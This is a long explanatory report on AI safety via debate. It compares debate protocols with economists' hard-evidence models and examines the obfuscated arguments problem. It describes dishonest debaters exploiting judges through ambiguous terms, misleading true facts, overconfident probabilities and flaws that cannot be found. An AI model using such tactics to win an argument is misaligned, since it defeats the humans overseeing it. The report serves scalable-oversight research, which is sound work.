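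*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a companion post to *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, explains why this could matter in practice. An AI system may use shortcuts it learned in training to reach an answer in a few steps that people can't judge. An argument that people could check might be as long as all the text the system learned from.

A natural response is to use the short argument as a guide to the long one. Suppose the system's own reasoning takes 1,000 steps, and each expands into 1,000 steps that a person can check, so the full argument has a million steps. In a two-level debate, Alice writes out her 1,000 steps and Bob picks one. Alice expands only that step, and Bob picks a step of the expansion for the judge to check, so Alice writes only 2,000 steps in total.

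But Bob has to make his first choice before he sees any of the expansions. If neither debater knows which of the 1,000 steps is wrong, Bob may have to ask for every expansion, and the saving disappears. Prover-estimator debate keeps the recursion, but Bob instead estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice has to show where his estimates are wrong.

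## The conditions compared on one example

The invoice computation from the previous section also works as an evidence game. Alice again claims a total of $90,000 instead of $80,000, because she has counted the $10,000 family holiday on invoice 700 as a business expense. Suppose the judge knows the amount on every invoice but not which invoices are business expenses. The state is the true record of the computation, a list of 1,024 yes-or-no decisions. There are 2<sup>1,024</sup> possible records, a number with 309 digits.

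The invoices are the evidence. Showing the judge invoice *i* proves the right decision at step *i* and nothing about the other steps, assuming that the judge reads it correctly. Write d<sub>i</sub>(θ) for the right decision on invoice *i* in state θ. If a debater can show one invoice or none, the evidence structure is

M(θ) = {nothing, (1, d<sub>1</sub>(θ)), (2, d<sub>2</sub>(θ)), …, (1024, d<sub>1024</sub>(θ))}.

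Showing invoice 700 rules out half of the possible records, including Alice's. Anything Alice and Bob merely write or say about the totals is cheap talk.

### Work that joins the two literatures

*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) comes closest to this set-up. In its model, two debaters simultaneously present one argument each, and the true situation limits which arguments each debater has. The judge announces in advance which arguments beat which.

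In Heckett and Conitzer's main example, a politician wants to know whether rises in the minimum wage have tended to go with higher or lower productivity. One economist can cite 32 cases for one answer and another can cite only 8 for the other, but the politician has time for just four from each. Both can supply four, so the number of cases they present doesn't help the politician choose between them. The politician can instead favour sets of cases that pass an arbitrary test, such as coming from countries with seven-letter names. The first economist can form 35,960 different sets of four and the second only 70, so the first is much more likely to have one that passes. Heckett and Conitzer show that if the economists know each other's cases, a randomly drawn rule of this kind can pick the right economist at least 99.99% of the time.

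This method suits disputes in which more arguments support the true answer than the false one. It would do badly with the invoices, where Alice can point to 1,023 correct steps and Bob to one wrong one. Heckett and Conitzer also prove that, in general, telling whether there is a rule that always picks the right winner is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. But whoever designs the rule faces that difficulty, and the model takes the debaters' arguments as given.

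Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, apply hard evidence to what an AI system can do. Passing a test is hard evidence because a capable system can withhold it by failing on purpose, but a weak system cannot fake it. They assume that if system A can pass itself off as B, and B as C, then A can pass itself off as C. This amounts to Green and Laffont's nested range condition, which normality guarantees. Their evidence is about the systems, not the steps of an argument.

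Neither paper compares normality and refutability with the decomposability of an argument, so the correspondences below are this report's own. Each comes with either a proof or a warning that it is only an analogy.

### Normality and refutability

Normality holds if the judge will read all 1,024 invoices. The complete pile exists in only one state, so presenting it rules out every other state, and no other presentation could rule out more.

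The condition fails if the judge will read fewer than 1,024 invoices. Suppose a debater shows as many invoices as the judge allows and leaves out invoice *j*. Another possible record differs from the true one only at step *j*. If that record were the true one, the debater could still show the same invoices, but not invoice *j* with its actual decision. Including invoice *j* would therefore have ruled that record out, so the presentation was not maximal evidence. The same argument applies to any choice of invoices.

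For normality, the limit on the total number of documents a party can show matters, not the limit per round. Bull and Watson discuss models by Deneckere and Severinov and by Forges and Koessler in which a party shows one document per round but can continue until it has shown them all. This is as good as showing them together, so normality holds. Debates end much sooner, and Bull and Watson mention time limits, "such as in a debate", as a possible reason why some real evidence structures are not normal.

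Doubly-efficient debate does not restore normality either, even though Alice writes out all 1,024 running totals. The totals are only claims, and the judge still reads just one invoice. A judge who could read every invoice would not need a debate.

One informed party alone can reveal only a little under such a limit. Lipman describes a model by Fishman and Hagerty in which a seller can prove whether any given feature of a product is good, but has time to show only one. In one equilibrium, the seller shows a good feature chosen at random, and the buyer learns only that at least one feature is good. In another, the seller shows the first good feature on the list, so the buyer also learns that all the earlier ones are bad, but still learns nothing about the later ones.

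Refutability holds with a single invoice, as it did in the earlier example with ten yes-or-no facts. Every state has the same number of items, so no state's evidence is only a part of another's, and any item meets the burden of proof. Any false record differs from the true one on at least one invoice, and showing that invoice refutes the false record.

The corresponding result in debate, from Li and colleagues, is that a false claim always has a false subclaim. The two statements are equivalent for this computation because a record is false exactly when at least one of its steps is false.

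Both statements are about complete records. If Alice says only that the total is $90,000, invoice 700 does not refute her, because other business expenses might make up the difference. She has to commit to particular steps before a single invoice can prove her wrong, so the rules of debate require her to give intermediate totals. Bob can also refute a record whose total is right. If Alice had counted the holiday but left out a genuine $10,000 expense, she would have reached the correct $80,000, and Bob could still have beaten her with invoice 700.

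### Hearing the record first

Bob has to know what Alice claims before he chooses his invoice. To see why, suppose they act at the same time. Alice wants a high total and Bob wants a low one, like the lawyers in the damages case, and one side's gain is always the other's loss. By the weak revelation result, we can assume both are supposed to name the true record, while Bob also shows an invoice.

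Consider a state in which none of the invoices is a business expense, and suppose that Bob would show invoice 1 there. Compare it with a state in which only invoice 2 is an expense, for $500. Now Alice names the second record, while Bob names the first and shows invoice 1. This can come about in two ways:

- The first record is true and Alice is lying. To deter her, the judge must set the total no higher than zero.
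- The second record is true and Bob is lying. To deter him, the judge must set the total no lower than $500.

The judge sees the same thing in both cases, so no rule can deter both lies. This is Bull and Watson's argument about the evidence Q and R, applied to invoices.

Checking an invoice at random would help only if the judge could impose very large penalties. A random check finds a single wrong step once in 1,024 times, so if Alice stood to gain $10,000 from it, the penalty for being caught would have to be at least $10.23 million to deter her. If she names her record first, the judge doesn't need a random check, because Bob shows invoice 700.

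Heckett and Conitzer handle longer debates by having each side choose a complete strategy at the start, and they warn that this can make the model dramatically larger. In this example, Bob's strategy would have to specify an invoice for each of the 2<sup>1,024</sup> records that Alice might claim.

The evidence game, however, needs only two moves, in which Alice names a record and Bob shows an invoice. Ten rounds of halving would gain nothing there, because economists usually don't count the work of sending or reading a message, however long it is. In a debate, this recursion saves the debaters and the judge work, because Alice states eleven totals instead of 1,024.

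### Opposed rewards

If we treat the verdict as the receiver's action, a debate meets Lipman and Seppi's condition of conflicting preferences by design, since only one debater can win.

This is only an analogy, because senders in economic models usually care what the receiver concludes, as a company cares about its tax bill. A debater that cares only about its reward has no reason to prefer $90,000 to $80,000. Alice cannot lose by giving the true record, but she loses with a false one as soon as Bob shows the right invoice. The judge therefore doesn't need to know which total either debater prefers.

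But an AI system may have its own preferences. Bergemann and colleagues model an agent's payoff as the sum of the designer's reward and a private preference that the designer does not know. If training had given both debaters a strong enough preference for large deductions, Bob might not object to the holiday. In one of their examples, the designer can cancel out such preferences because giving rewards takes nothing from the designer and rewards have no upper limit, but this works only if the agents have suitably different beliefs about one another. Zero-sum rewards must therefore outweigh the debaters' other preferences to create the conflict that economists assume.

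| Economists' condition | With 1,024 invoices | Nearest feature of debate | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normality | Holds only if the judge reads them all | A judge who needs no debate | Proved for this example |
| Refutability | Holds with one invoice | A false claim has a false subclaim | Equivalent in this example |
| Speaking in turn | Bob must hear the record before choosing | Alice divides a claim, then Bob picks a part | Proved for this example |
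| Conflicting interests | Bob must gain by refuting Alice | Zero-sum rewards | Analogy |
| None | Bob must find the wrong step | The honest debater can tell which subclaim is false | None |

### Evidence that exists and evidence that can be found

The last row of the table has no economic condition because the basic models assume that a party can produce whatever evidence it has. Bull and Watson distinguish the existence of evidence from the cost of producing it, and explicitly assume the cost away. They think the model is probably a good approximation when the cost is small.

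Refutability requires that for every true state and every false claim, some refuting item exists. A debater also needs a method for finding that item from what they know, in the time available. Bob could point to invoice 700 by luck, but he may have no way of knowing that he should.

With the invoices, Bob can repeat the whole computation. He cannot do much better if the only way to learn whether a step is right is to look at its invoice. This follows from a general lower bound that Li and colleagues prove, and for the invoices the argument is short:

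1. Treat Bob and the judge as a single checker that looks at no more than *m* invoices. When Alice's record is entirely correct, there must be at least one invoice that the checker looks at with a probability of *m*/1,024 or less.
2. Now suppose that this invoice is Alice's only mistake. The checker behaves exactly as before unless it looks there, so its chance of accepting the record changes by at most *m*/1,024.
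3. If the checker is to accept the correct record at least 95% of the time and the false one at most 5% of the time, that chance has to fall by at least 90 percentage points. So *m* must be at least 0.9 × 1,024, which means 922 invoices.

The judge needs only one invoice to see that Alice is wrong, but somebody has to look at about 922 to find it, which Bob can do. In a tree of width 10 and depth 10, where a claim is true only if all its subclaims are, the same argument means somebody would have to look at nine billion leaves. Refutability holds equally in that tree, since one false leaf refutes the whole record.

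One related problem that economists have studied is evidence that may not turn up. Bull and Watson suggest including luck in a party's type, so that someone who made an investment and can prove it has a different type from someone who made it and has no proof. We could likewise distinguish a Bob who has found the mistake from one who has not. The second Bob has nothing he knows how to use, so Alice's false record survives. This distinction describes the failure but does not help us predict when it will happen.

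*Implementation with Uncertain Evidence* (2022) deals with lies that a party can refute only with small probability. If a lie is punished only when someone refutes it, the penalty may have to be inversely proportional to that probability, as with the random check of invoices. The paper's mechanism avoids such penalties by using forecasts that reveal how likely a refutation is. In its model, however, the chance of a refutation is a known feature of the state, whereas Bob's chance of finding a mistake also depends on how well he searches and where Alice has put it.

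*Direct Implementation with Evidence* (2021) takes the cost of evidence into account. A party can challenge a claim if some piece of evidence is relatively cheaper to produce in the true state than it would be if the claim were true. A suitable payment then makes the challenge worthwhile only when the claim is false. Whether a party can refute a claim therefore depends on the payments offered as well as the evidence. By analogy, Bob's reward for winning has to cover the cost of his search. A modest reward might cover checking 1,024 invoices, but it is hard to see what reward would be enough for nine billion leaves if Bob doesn't have the computing power to check them.

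A smaller literature deals with computation directly. *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (2020) notes that very little was known about computation in persuasion with evidence, and shows that a sender's best strategy can be intractable even to approximate. In *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, Wojtowicz (2024) considers a persuader looking for a set of facts that will raise a listener's belief above a threshold. He argues that such sets are hard to find but easy to check once supplied.

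Grastien (2025), in *Complexity Results of Persuasion*, found that this proof of hardness was wrong because it relied on the case in which the listener must become certain, which is easy. Grastien gives a new proof that the problem is hard in general. Debate has a similar contrast between finding and checking, but a debater may not yet have discovered the fact that matters, while these persuaders already have all their facts and struggle to choose among them.

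### Neither condition implies the other

Evidence can satisfy both economic conditions even when nobody can find it. Suppose Alice says no combination opens a safe. Bob knows she is wrong because he once saw it open, but he did not see the 12-digit combination. A party can open the safe only if some combination works, but can leave it shut either way. A failed attempt proves nothing, because anyone can misdial on purpose.

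The evidence structure here is the same as for the rare coin. Opening the safe is maximal evidence that a combination works, and leaving it shut is maximal evidence in the other state, so normality holds. Refutability also holds, because opening the safe refutes Alice's claim, and anyone who claims that a combination works can be required to open it.

Alice can also divide her claim in two, saying that no combination in the first half of the range works and that none in the second half does. After 40 rounds of halving, only one combination is left, and the judge can dial it. If her claim is false, one of the two halves is false in every round. But Bob cannot tell which, and finding the working combination at one try a second could take him about 32,000 years. If dialling is the only way to learn anything, the lower bound for the invoices also applies here, so dividing the range differently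 would not help.

A findable flaw doesn't guarantee refutability either. Suppose a contractor has a licence, an insurance certificate or both, and the judge has time to see one document. Alice and Bob know which documents exist and can each produce any of them. This is the Q and R structure again, with the licence as Q and the certificate as R. Refutability fails because neither document alone meets the burden of proof for the claim that the contractor has both.

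Yet the claim that Alice has both documents divides into two subclaims, one for each document. If the claim is false, Bob knows which document is missing and picks that subclaim, so Alice cannot produce the document and loses. If the claim is true, she can produce whichever one he picks. If Alice claims that a document is missing when it exists, Bob produces it. The judge can safely treat a failure to produce a document as proof that it does not exist, because the debater who needs it wants to win.

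The argument tree succeeds here because Alice has to answer only the doubt Bob raises, which is also why Ben-Porath and Lipman's dispute procedure succeeds.

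## Why steps that pass a check may not support the conclusion

If the judge in the contractor example had time to read two documents, the judge would not need an argument tree. The licence exists only in states X and Y, and the certificate only in Y and Z, so a judge who saw both would know the state is Y.

Hard evidence always combines this way. Each item m leaves the set E<sub>m</sub> of states in which a party could have presented it, so several items together leave only states in the intersection

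E<sub>m<sub>1</sub></sub> ∩ E<sub>m<sub>2</sub></sub> ∩ … ∩ E<sub>m<sub>k</sub></sub>.

The true state is always in this intersection, because every item must exist in the true state. Errors therefore cannot build up, however many items there are. The only obstacle is that a party may be unable to present all the items it needs.

Evidence in a disclosure game can support a conclusion because each item rules out a fixed set of states with certainty, wherever anyone uses it. The receiver can also see whether the conclusion holds in every state that remains. In AI debate, an argument in words can fail any of these conditions, even if every step passes the judge's check.

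### Small doubts add up

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of which must be right, and the judge is 99% sure of each. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole argument is right is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. Checking each step more carefully does not improve this chance if the number of steps grows in proportion to the added reliability. With a million steps and 99.9999% confidence in each, the chance is still about 37%.

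Brown-Cohen and colleagues' doubly-efficient protocol for uncertain judgements allows for this with a number, K, which measures how much such errors can grow. When every step must be right, K can be about as large as the number of steps, T. The protocol saves work only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T.

The 37% figure also assumes that the steps' errors are independent, and other results are possible if they are not. If 20 steps are each wrong in exactly one of 100 equally likely cases, the argument is right in at least 80 cases, because the errors can fall in at most 20 different ones. It is right in at most 99, which happens when all the steps are wrong in the same case.

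| How the errors are related | 20 steps at 99% | 100 steps at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Each step fails in a different case | 80% | 0% |
| The errors are independent | 82% | 37% |
| All steps fail in the same case | 99% | 99% |

In general, if each of n steps is wrong with probability ε, the chance that all are right lies between 1 − nε (or zero, if that is negative) and 1 − ε. The chance can be zero, as in the table, even when each step is probably right. For example, in a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99% chance of losing, but they can't all lose.

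A judge who checks steps one at a time cannot tell which row of the table applies, because each step has the same 1% error rate in every row.

Shared errors are the best case for a chain of steps, but they can make a majority vote much less reliable. Suppose 11 studies each have a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. If their errors all come from the same data set, the studies are all wrong together, so the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and adding more studies that use that data set doesn't help.

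*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* raises the problem of correlated evidence for an earlier version of prover-estimator debate, which relied on independent evidence for each subclaim. If the correlation between errors is even 0.01, averaging any number of items of evidence is no more precise than averaging 100 independent ones.

The judges may be one source of shared errors. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, notes that both the UK AI Security Institute's work on debate and Anthropic's research agenda identify systematic human error as a weak point. If people tend to misjudge a certain kind of step, they will misjudge it wherever it occurs in the tree.

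### The same problem in court

Courts face a version of this problem when a case has several parts. *Beliefs and Probabilities* (Clermont, 2023) quotes a standard jury instruction for American civil cases, which requires the plaintiff to prove every essential element of a claim by a preponderance of the evidence. This means each element must be more likely true than not.

Suppose a jury is 70% sure that Dave caused an accident and 70% sure that whoever caused it was negligent. Both elements meet the more-likely-than-not standard. But if the two are independent, the chance that Dave negligently caused the accident is 49%, so the plaintiff wins a case that is more likely false than true. Legal scholars call this the conjunction paradox.

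One response is to apply the standard to the whole case and use the *product rule*:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

The usual worry about requiring the whole claim to reach 50% is that claims with many elements become very hard to prove. If the elements are independent and equally strong, the plaintiff would need about 71% on each of two elements to reach 50% overall, or about 93% on each of ten.

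Clermont makes a different objection, that multiplying probabilities wrongly treats missing evidence as evidence against the claim. Probability divides everything unknown between "true" and "false", so an 80% probability based on thin evidence looks the same as one based on thorough evidence, although the first leaves far more unknown.

He prefers the *minimum rule*, under which belief in the whole case equals belief in its weakest element. Two elements at 0.7 give a case at 0.7, so if every element meets the standard, the whole case does too. In his system, a degree of belief measures how far the evidence has proved something, and some belief can remain uncommitted. A belief of 0.4 that Dave caused the accident therefore does not imply a belief of 0.6 that he did not.

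The minimum rule ignores how many elements there are. Clermont himself calculates that if ten independent claims each have a 90% probability, there is a 65% chance that at least one is wrong. The minimum rule would still assign 0.9 to the claims taken together, whether there were ten or ten thousand. Clermont accepts that a book with a thousand propositions probably contains an error, and deals with this by treating the number of propositions as new evidence that can lower the belief that all of them are true. An argument with thousands of steps would constantly need this exception, though it may rarely matter in a trial with four or five elements.

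If we read the degrees of belief as probabilities, the minimum rule always gives the highest value that the bounds above allow. That value is correct only if the weakest element is wrong whenever any other element is. Clermont would reject reading degrees of belief as probabilities, but he recommends ordinary probability for anyone betting on a series of claims that will turn out true or false. Developers who train systems by debate are in a similar position, since they want the winning answer to be right as often as possible. The product rule is the better guide for them, provided they use the right conditional probabilities.

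### Getting honest probabilities

Debaters need a reason to state probabilities accurately. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), report on experiments in which people debated physics questions before judges who knew less physics. They found that having the judge only declare a winner can reward overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. An honest debater says 98%, and a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge picks whoever gave the higher probability to the true outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time.

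Their solution is a *proper scoring rule*, which gives debaters the highest average score for stating the probability they believe. For example, each debater's score could be the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. The dishonest debater then scores 0.02 more than the honest one when the claim is true, but 5.3 less when it is false. Exaggerating lowers the dishonest debater's score by about 0.09 points on average. Training has to maximise the average score rather than the number of wins.

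Such a rule works only if someone can settle the claims accurately enough. Barnes and Christiano partly mapped out two honest arguments about physics. Each already had around 30 claims with less than half the tree expanded, and the largest disagreement over a leaf claim was between about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater, a requirement they consider probably unreasonable.

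Accurate probabilities for separate claims can also mislead a judge. In one of Barnes and Christiano's examples, a dishonest debater's case requires both A and B to be true. The honest debater has good reason to think they cannot both be true, but doesn't know which is false. If the honest debater gives each a probability of 50%, a judge who assumes the claims are independent will conclude there is a 25% chance that both are true. The two figures alone are consistent with any chance of both being true from 0% to 50%, by the bounds above.

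Barnes and Christiano call this the problem of *dependent answers*. They address it by making each answer conditional on the opponent's earlier answers. The honest debater says that A is 50% likely and that B is 0% likely if A is true. The product rule then gives the right result, 50% × 0% = 0%. This works for any number of claims, as long as the debaters can work out the conditional probabilities.

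In the current version of prover-estimator debate, Bob handles dependence by giving a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that this can take a lot of computation. For q subclaims there are 2<sup>q</sup> combinations, and their bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2<sup>3q</sup>. That factor is 64 for two subclaims but about 10<sup>18</sup> for twenty, so Alice can divide a claim into only a few parts at a time.

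### When a word changes meaning

A licence rules out the same states in every part of an argument, but a sentence may rule out different states in different parts. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020), an earlier report on the same line of research, describes how a debater can exploit this. To establish Y, the debater argues that X is true and that X implies Y. But X has two meanings. Under the first, X is true but does not imply Y. Under the second, X implies Y but is false. The debater uses the first meaning if the opponent disputes X, and the second if the opponent disputes the implication. Either step can therefore pass a check, even though no single meaning of X makes both steps correct.

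For example, there are four prime numbers up to 10: 2, 3, 5 and 7. A dishonest debater might say there are five, because there are three from 0 to 5 and two from 5 to 10. Each count is right if it includes both ends of the range, but adding them counts 5 twice.

A switch in what a term refers to was much harder to expose in the physics debates. One question concerned an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a tub of water. A debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. The ice alone does displace more water, but the water spills over only if the ice and the air bubble together displace more, which they don't. Debaters had only 250 characters for an argument, and Barnes and colleagues found that attempts to explain the switch did not work reliably.

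Asking for a definition resolves an ambiguity if the definition is short. But some concepts take more text to define than the judge can read, so a debater can always leave some ambiguity. A similar problem arises when Alice and Bob halve a computation whose memory is too large for the judge to read. Alice can only partly describe the states at the start, middle and end of each stretch. Each half may fit many complete midpoint states, even if no single state fits both. Bob then has no practical way to tell which half to dispute.

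*Cross-examination* makes it harder to switch meanings. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater. The opponent can question the copy later, and the copy has no information about which part of the argument the debate has moved on to. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that, for a language model, this only requires removing the other messages from the text the model sees.

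In the prime number example, Bob can ask a copy of Alice whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the copy says no, Alice's second count is wrong. If it says yes, Bob can object that her two ranges overlap. If different copies give different answers, he can show the judge the contradiction. Barnes told the podcast host Daniel Filan that questioning saved copies forces debaters to tell a consistent story, and that this made debate seem much more promising to her.

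### What cross-examination adds in theory

Cross-examination lets Alice defend a proof that is far too long to write down. Bob asks separate copies of her about individual lines. The copies don't know what the others were asked, so their answers can be reliably consistent only if they all come from the same fixed proof. Bob can then look for a bad step in that proof, or expose the inconsistency if the copies aren't answering from the same one.

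Barnes and colleagues report that this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, as do Brown-Cohen and colleagues. NEXP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a yes answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. Such a proof might have 2<sup>100</sup> lines, but the judge reads only a few of them.

Like the original PSPACE result, this one assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano later concluded that if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computation, we can trust only conclusions in the much more modest class MA. A yes answer in MA has a polynomial-length proof that a judge can check in polynomial time using random choices, with a small chance of error. Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, adds that these results describe optimal play and do not mean that a person could verify the answer.

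Barnes and colleagues also list practical concerns. For example, a debater might avoid committing to anything by saying that a question is badly framed. They hope to limit this by letting the opponent quote the evasive answer if the debater later relies on the same point.

They also suspect that the game may have no equilibrium. A debater may want to be unpredictable to its opponent but consistent with its own copies, even though the opponent is also a copy of the same model. They compare this to two teams of identical players playing rock-paper-scissors, where teammates must make the same move but cannot confer in secret. If there is no equilibrium, we learn nothing about training from a guarantee that covers every equilibrium.

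### True claims that mislead

An argument can also fail when every subclaim is true, certain and clear. Suppose Alice wants to deduct a $10,000 hotel bill. She says that the bill is genuine, that the company's director stayed at the hotel, and that the director attended a trade conference in the same city that month. All three claims are true, but the stay began a week after the conference ended.

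Bob has no false subclaim to pick. Li and colleagues' proof that a false claim always has a false subclaim does not help him, because it assumes a combining rule that gives the right answer whenever the subclaims are right. Alice's three facts leave some states in which the stay was for work and others in which it was a holiday. They would support her conclusion only if the stay was for work in every remaining state. The receiver in an economic model can check this directly because they know the evidence structure, but the two sides in a debate may have to argue about it.

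Barnes and Christiano call this the problem of misleading implications. Their remedy is to include in each round the question of which answer is better, given that round's subclaims and answers. Like listing the implication as a subclaim, this lets Bob dispute the inference itself. He can then say that the director arrived after the conference, and the judge can settle this by comparing two dates.

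Assessing an inference is a less local task than assessing a single claim, because the judge has to consider several claims together and ask what they leave out. The rules in the earlier report keep this manageable by limiting each argument to between two and four claims. There is also a regress, because Bob's objection to Alice's inference is itself an argument, and Alice can question whether his claims support it. At some point the judge has to see, without further argument, that one thing follows from another.

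A debater can also gain an advantage by choosing how to break the problem down. Barnes and colleagues saw dishonest debaters set up the wrong framework and then make true claims within it. The honest side seemed to do worse when it could only attack the other side's argument. The researchers therefore had both debaters present their own arguments at the same time, so the judge would also see a better way to approach the question.

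Even so, Bob has to know what is wrong with Alice's argument. If he had a reliable reason to think the trip was a holiday but had never seen the dates, he would not know whether to dispute one of her facts or the inference she draws from them.

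## Arguments with a flaw that neither debater can find

Alice's argument about the hotel bill has only three claims, so Bob has few places to look for a flaw. If her case for the deduction had 1,000 steps, he could be certain that the trip was a holiday and still not know which step was wrong. Barnes and Christiano described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after testing debate with human debaters and judges. Irving and others had already pointed out that winning play can take more computation than the debaters have. Barnes and Christiano added that a dishonest person can often cause this in an ordinary argument about physics.

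### Why the judge cannot tell

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with an argument of 1,000 steps, and both debaters know that the conclusion is false. The problem arises under these conditions:

- The argument fails because of a few wrong steps, perhaps only one.
- It is so long that checking steps at random would probably miss them.
- Neither debater knows where they are.
- Some true conclusions also need long arguments that a few wrong steps would ruin.

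If one of the argument's 1,000 steps is wrong and Bob can't find it, he can honestly say only that each step has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. If the judge checks one step at random and trusts the argument when that step is right, Alice wins 999 times in 1,000.

If the judge instead distrusts any long argument that the opponent insists contains a mistake, a dishonest Bob can win every time. He can insist that there is a mistake somewhere even when Alice is honest and all 1,000 steps of her argument are right. To the judge, this debate looks almost the same as the one in which Alice is dishonest. In both, one debater says a mistake is unlikely enough to trust a complicated argument, and the other disagrees. Almost every step the judge checks is right even when Alice is dishonest.

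An honest Alice could avoid this problem by showing that Bob would have found any mistake in her argument, so the problem arises only if she can't show this. Bob may not have found a mistake even if there were one, or Alice may not know whether he would have. She may also know that he would have, but only from having seen many similar arguments, which is hard to explain to a judge who hasn't.

Cross-examination doesn't solve the problem. It catches debaters who change their answers, but Alice doesn't know where her mistake is either, so she can answer every question consistently.

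### A number whose factors nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with prime numbers. A prime has no factors except 1 and itself, so the obvious way to show that 91 is not prime is to find another factor, such as 7. But some tests work without finding one. For example, if an odd number n is prime, then dividing 2<sup>n−1</sup> by n leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2<sup>90</sup> by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is not prime, although this calculation doesn't reveal the factors 7 and 13.

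Their example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large secret primes. A computer can run a test of this kind on it with a few thousand multiplications. Searching for a factor could mean trying numbers with more than 300 digits.

Suppose neither debater can factor RSA-2048, and Alice claims that it is prime. A composite number always has a prime factor no larger than its square root. In a slightly simplified version of the example, Alice divides the range up to the square root in two and claims that the lower half contains no prime factor and that the upper half contains none either.

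Bob can use the fast test to prove that one of these claims is false, but not to find out which. If he could always identify the false half, he could find the factor after about 1,024 rounds of halving. Choosing correctly every time is therefore as hard as factoring the number.

Dividing the range into more pieces doesn't help Bob. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a version in which Alice lists many intervals at once. At most two of them contain a prime factor, so Bob may have to search them all.

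As with the safe in the earlier example, refutability holds because a factor would refute Alice, but Bob can't produce one.

He can still present the fast test, along with a proof that it works. Alice can reply that the proof contains a mistake but that she doesn't know where. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this reply to succeed, because the proof is fairly short and looking for a mistake in it is much easier than factoring RSA-2048. If nobody finds a mistake, that is some evidence that there isn't one, whereas failing to find a factor is no evidence that the number is prime. The judge could also learn to distrust arguments that divide up a huge search in this way. Barnes and Christiano are concerned about arguments where the difference is harder to see, and note that mathematicians have sometimes accepted incorrect proofs for years.

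### The physics debates of 2020

Barnes told Filan that the judges in the physics debates were online workers. The first ones were often inattentive or reasoned poorly, so the team began accepting only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions on a screening test correctly but got at least one easy physics problem wrong. Another participant, who didn't see the debate, settled any doubts about what a problem meant.

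Barnes and Christiano reported that, as far as they could tell, someone could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. They published examples about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. At every early branch of these argument trees, it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and there seemed to be no easy way to find it except by looking at every claim.

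They also looked for signs that could identify such arguments. One possible sign is that the whole argument depends on a long series of claims, but this was also true of the honest arguments from the previous section, which had 30 or so claims. An honest argument about three icebergs had more than 20 claims and had reached a leaf in only one branch.

Checking whether the argument matches how the debater reached the conclusion doesn't separate the two kinds either. An honest expert may have used shortcuts and intuition, and may have to construct a much longer argument for a layperson.

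These long trees help explain why judges often needed to be 99% confident about a leaf. A debater who is certain that one of 25 leaf claims is false, but has no idea which, will give each a 96% chance of being true. Suppose the honest debater says 99.9%. Under the logarithmic scoring rule from the previous section, a judge who believes the claim with probability c favours the honest debater only if

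c × ln(0.999/0.96) > (1 − c) × ln(0.04/0.001).

This requires c to be at least 98.9%.

The evidence consists of cases, and no failure rate has been measured. Barnes told Filan in 2021 that the team "haven't robustly experimentally shown" that the strategy works. They had written a number of these arguments and judged from reading them that someone could become good at it with practice. They had not systematically asked other experts to find the flaws. It was also less clear that obfuscation gave dishonest debaters much advantage in debates without a fixed structure, because they already had so many other ways to confuse the judge.

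### Small enough or robust enough

If Bob doesn't know where a flaw is, he can do no better than pick steps at random. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can support an argument only if random picks would expose a flaw when the argument is wrong. The argument must either be small enough for someone to find a single flaw, or robust enough to be correct unless it has many flaws.

If a fraction f of an argument's steps are wrong, the chance of finding at least one wrong step in k random checks is 1 − (1 − f)<sup>k</sup>. If one step in 1,024 is wrong, a 95% chance of finding an error takes about 3,070 checks. If one in a million is wrong, it takes about three million. But if an argument fails only when at least 10% of its steps are wrong, 29 checks give at least a 95% chance of finding an error in a failed argument of any length.

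In debate, each check means running another debate, so the number of checks is limited by how much computation developers can use in training. The arguments could still be too large for a person to follow unaided. But Barnes and Christiano point out that if developers have enough computation to check every step, they don't need a complicated debate. Both debaters can write out their arguments in full, and a model that has learned to imitate a human checker can read them.

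Li and colleagues later made this conclusion precise. Their example is a claim that rests on a majority of published papers. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 of them support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 don't support it, and Bob has a better than 25% chance of finding one of those by picking from the 66 at random. If she says that only 50 support the claim, a single paper that doesn't is enough to make the claim false, and his chance of finding it may be just 2%.

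Their lower bound, which gave 922 for the invoices, applies here too. A debate protocol that gets information about human judgements only through individual questions cannot do substantially better than such sampling.

Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are small or robust enough. An expert can often be 90% confident for good reasons without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. This is partly because people and AI systems learn many things from examples instead of reasoning them out.

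Barnes gave Filan the example of a model that relies on a rule of thumb because the rule worked throughout training. To defend it in a debate, the model would have to state how well the rule worked on each half of the training data, then on each half of those halves, and so on. But neither debater is likely to remember this, so an honest debater could have the right answer and still be unable to defend it.

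### Replies to the problem

The physics debates may make the problem look worse than it is. The questions are deliberately counterintuitive and sometimes confuse people with doctorates in physics. People who can solve a problem one way often can't assess a different solution. Debaters who knew their subject thoroughly might find the flaws, perhaps after a few weeks of practice with this kind of question.

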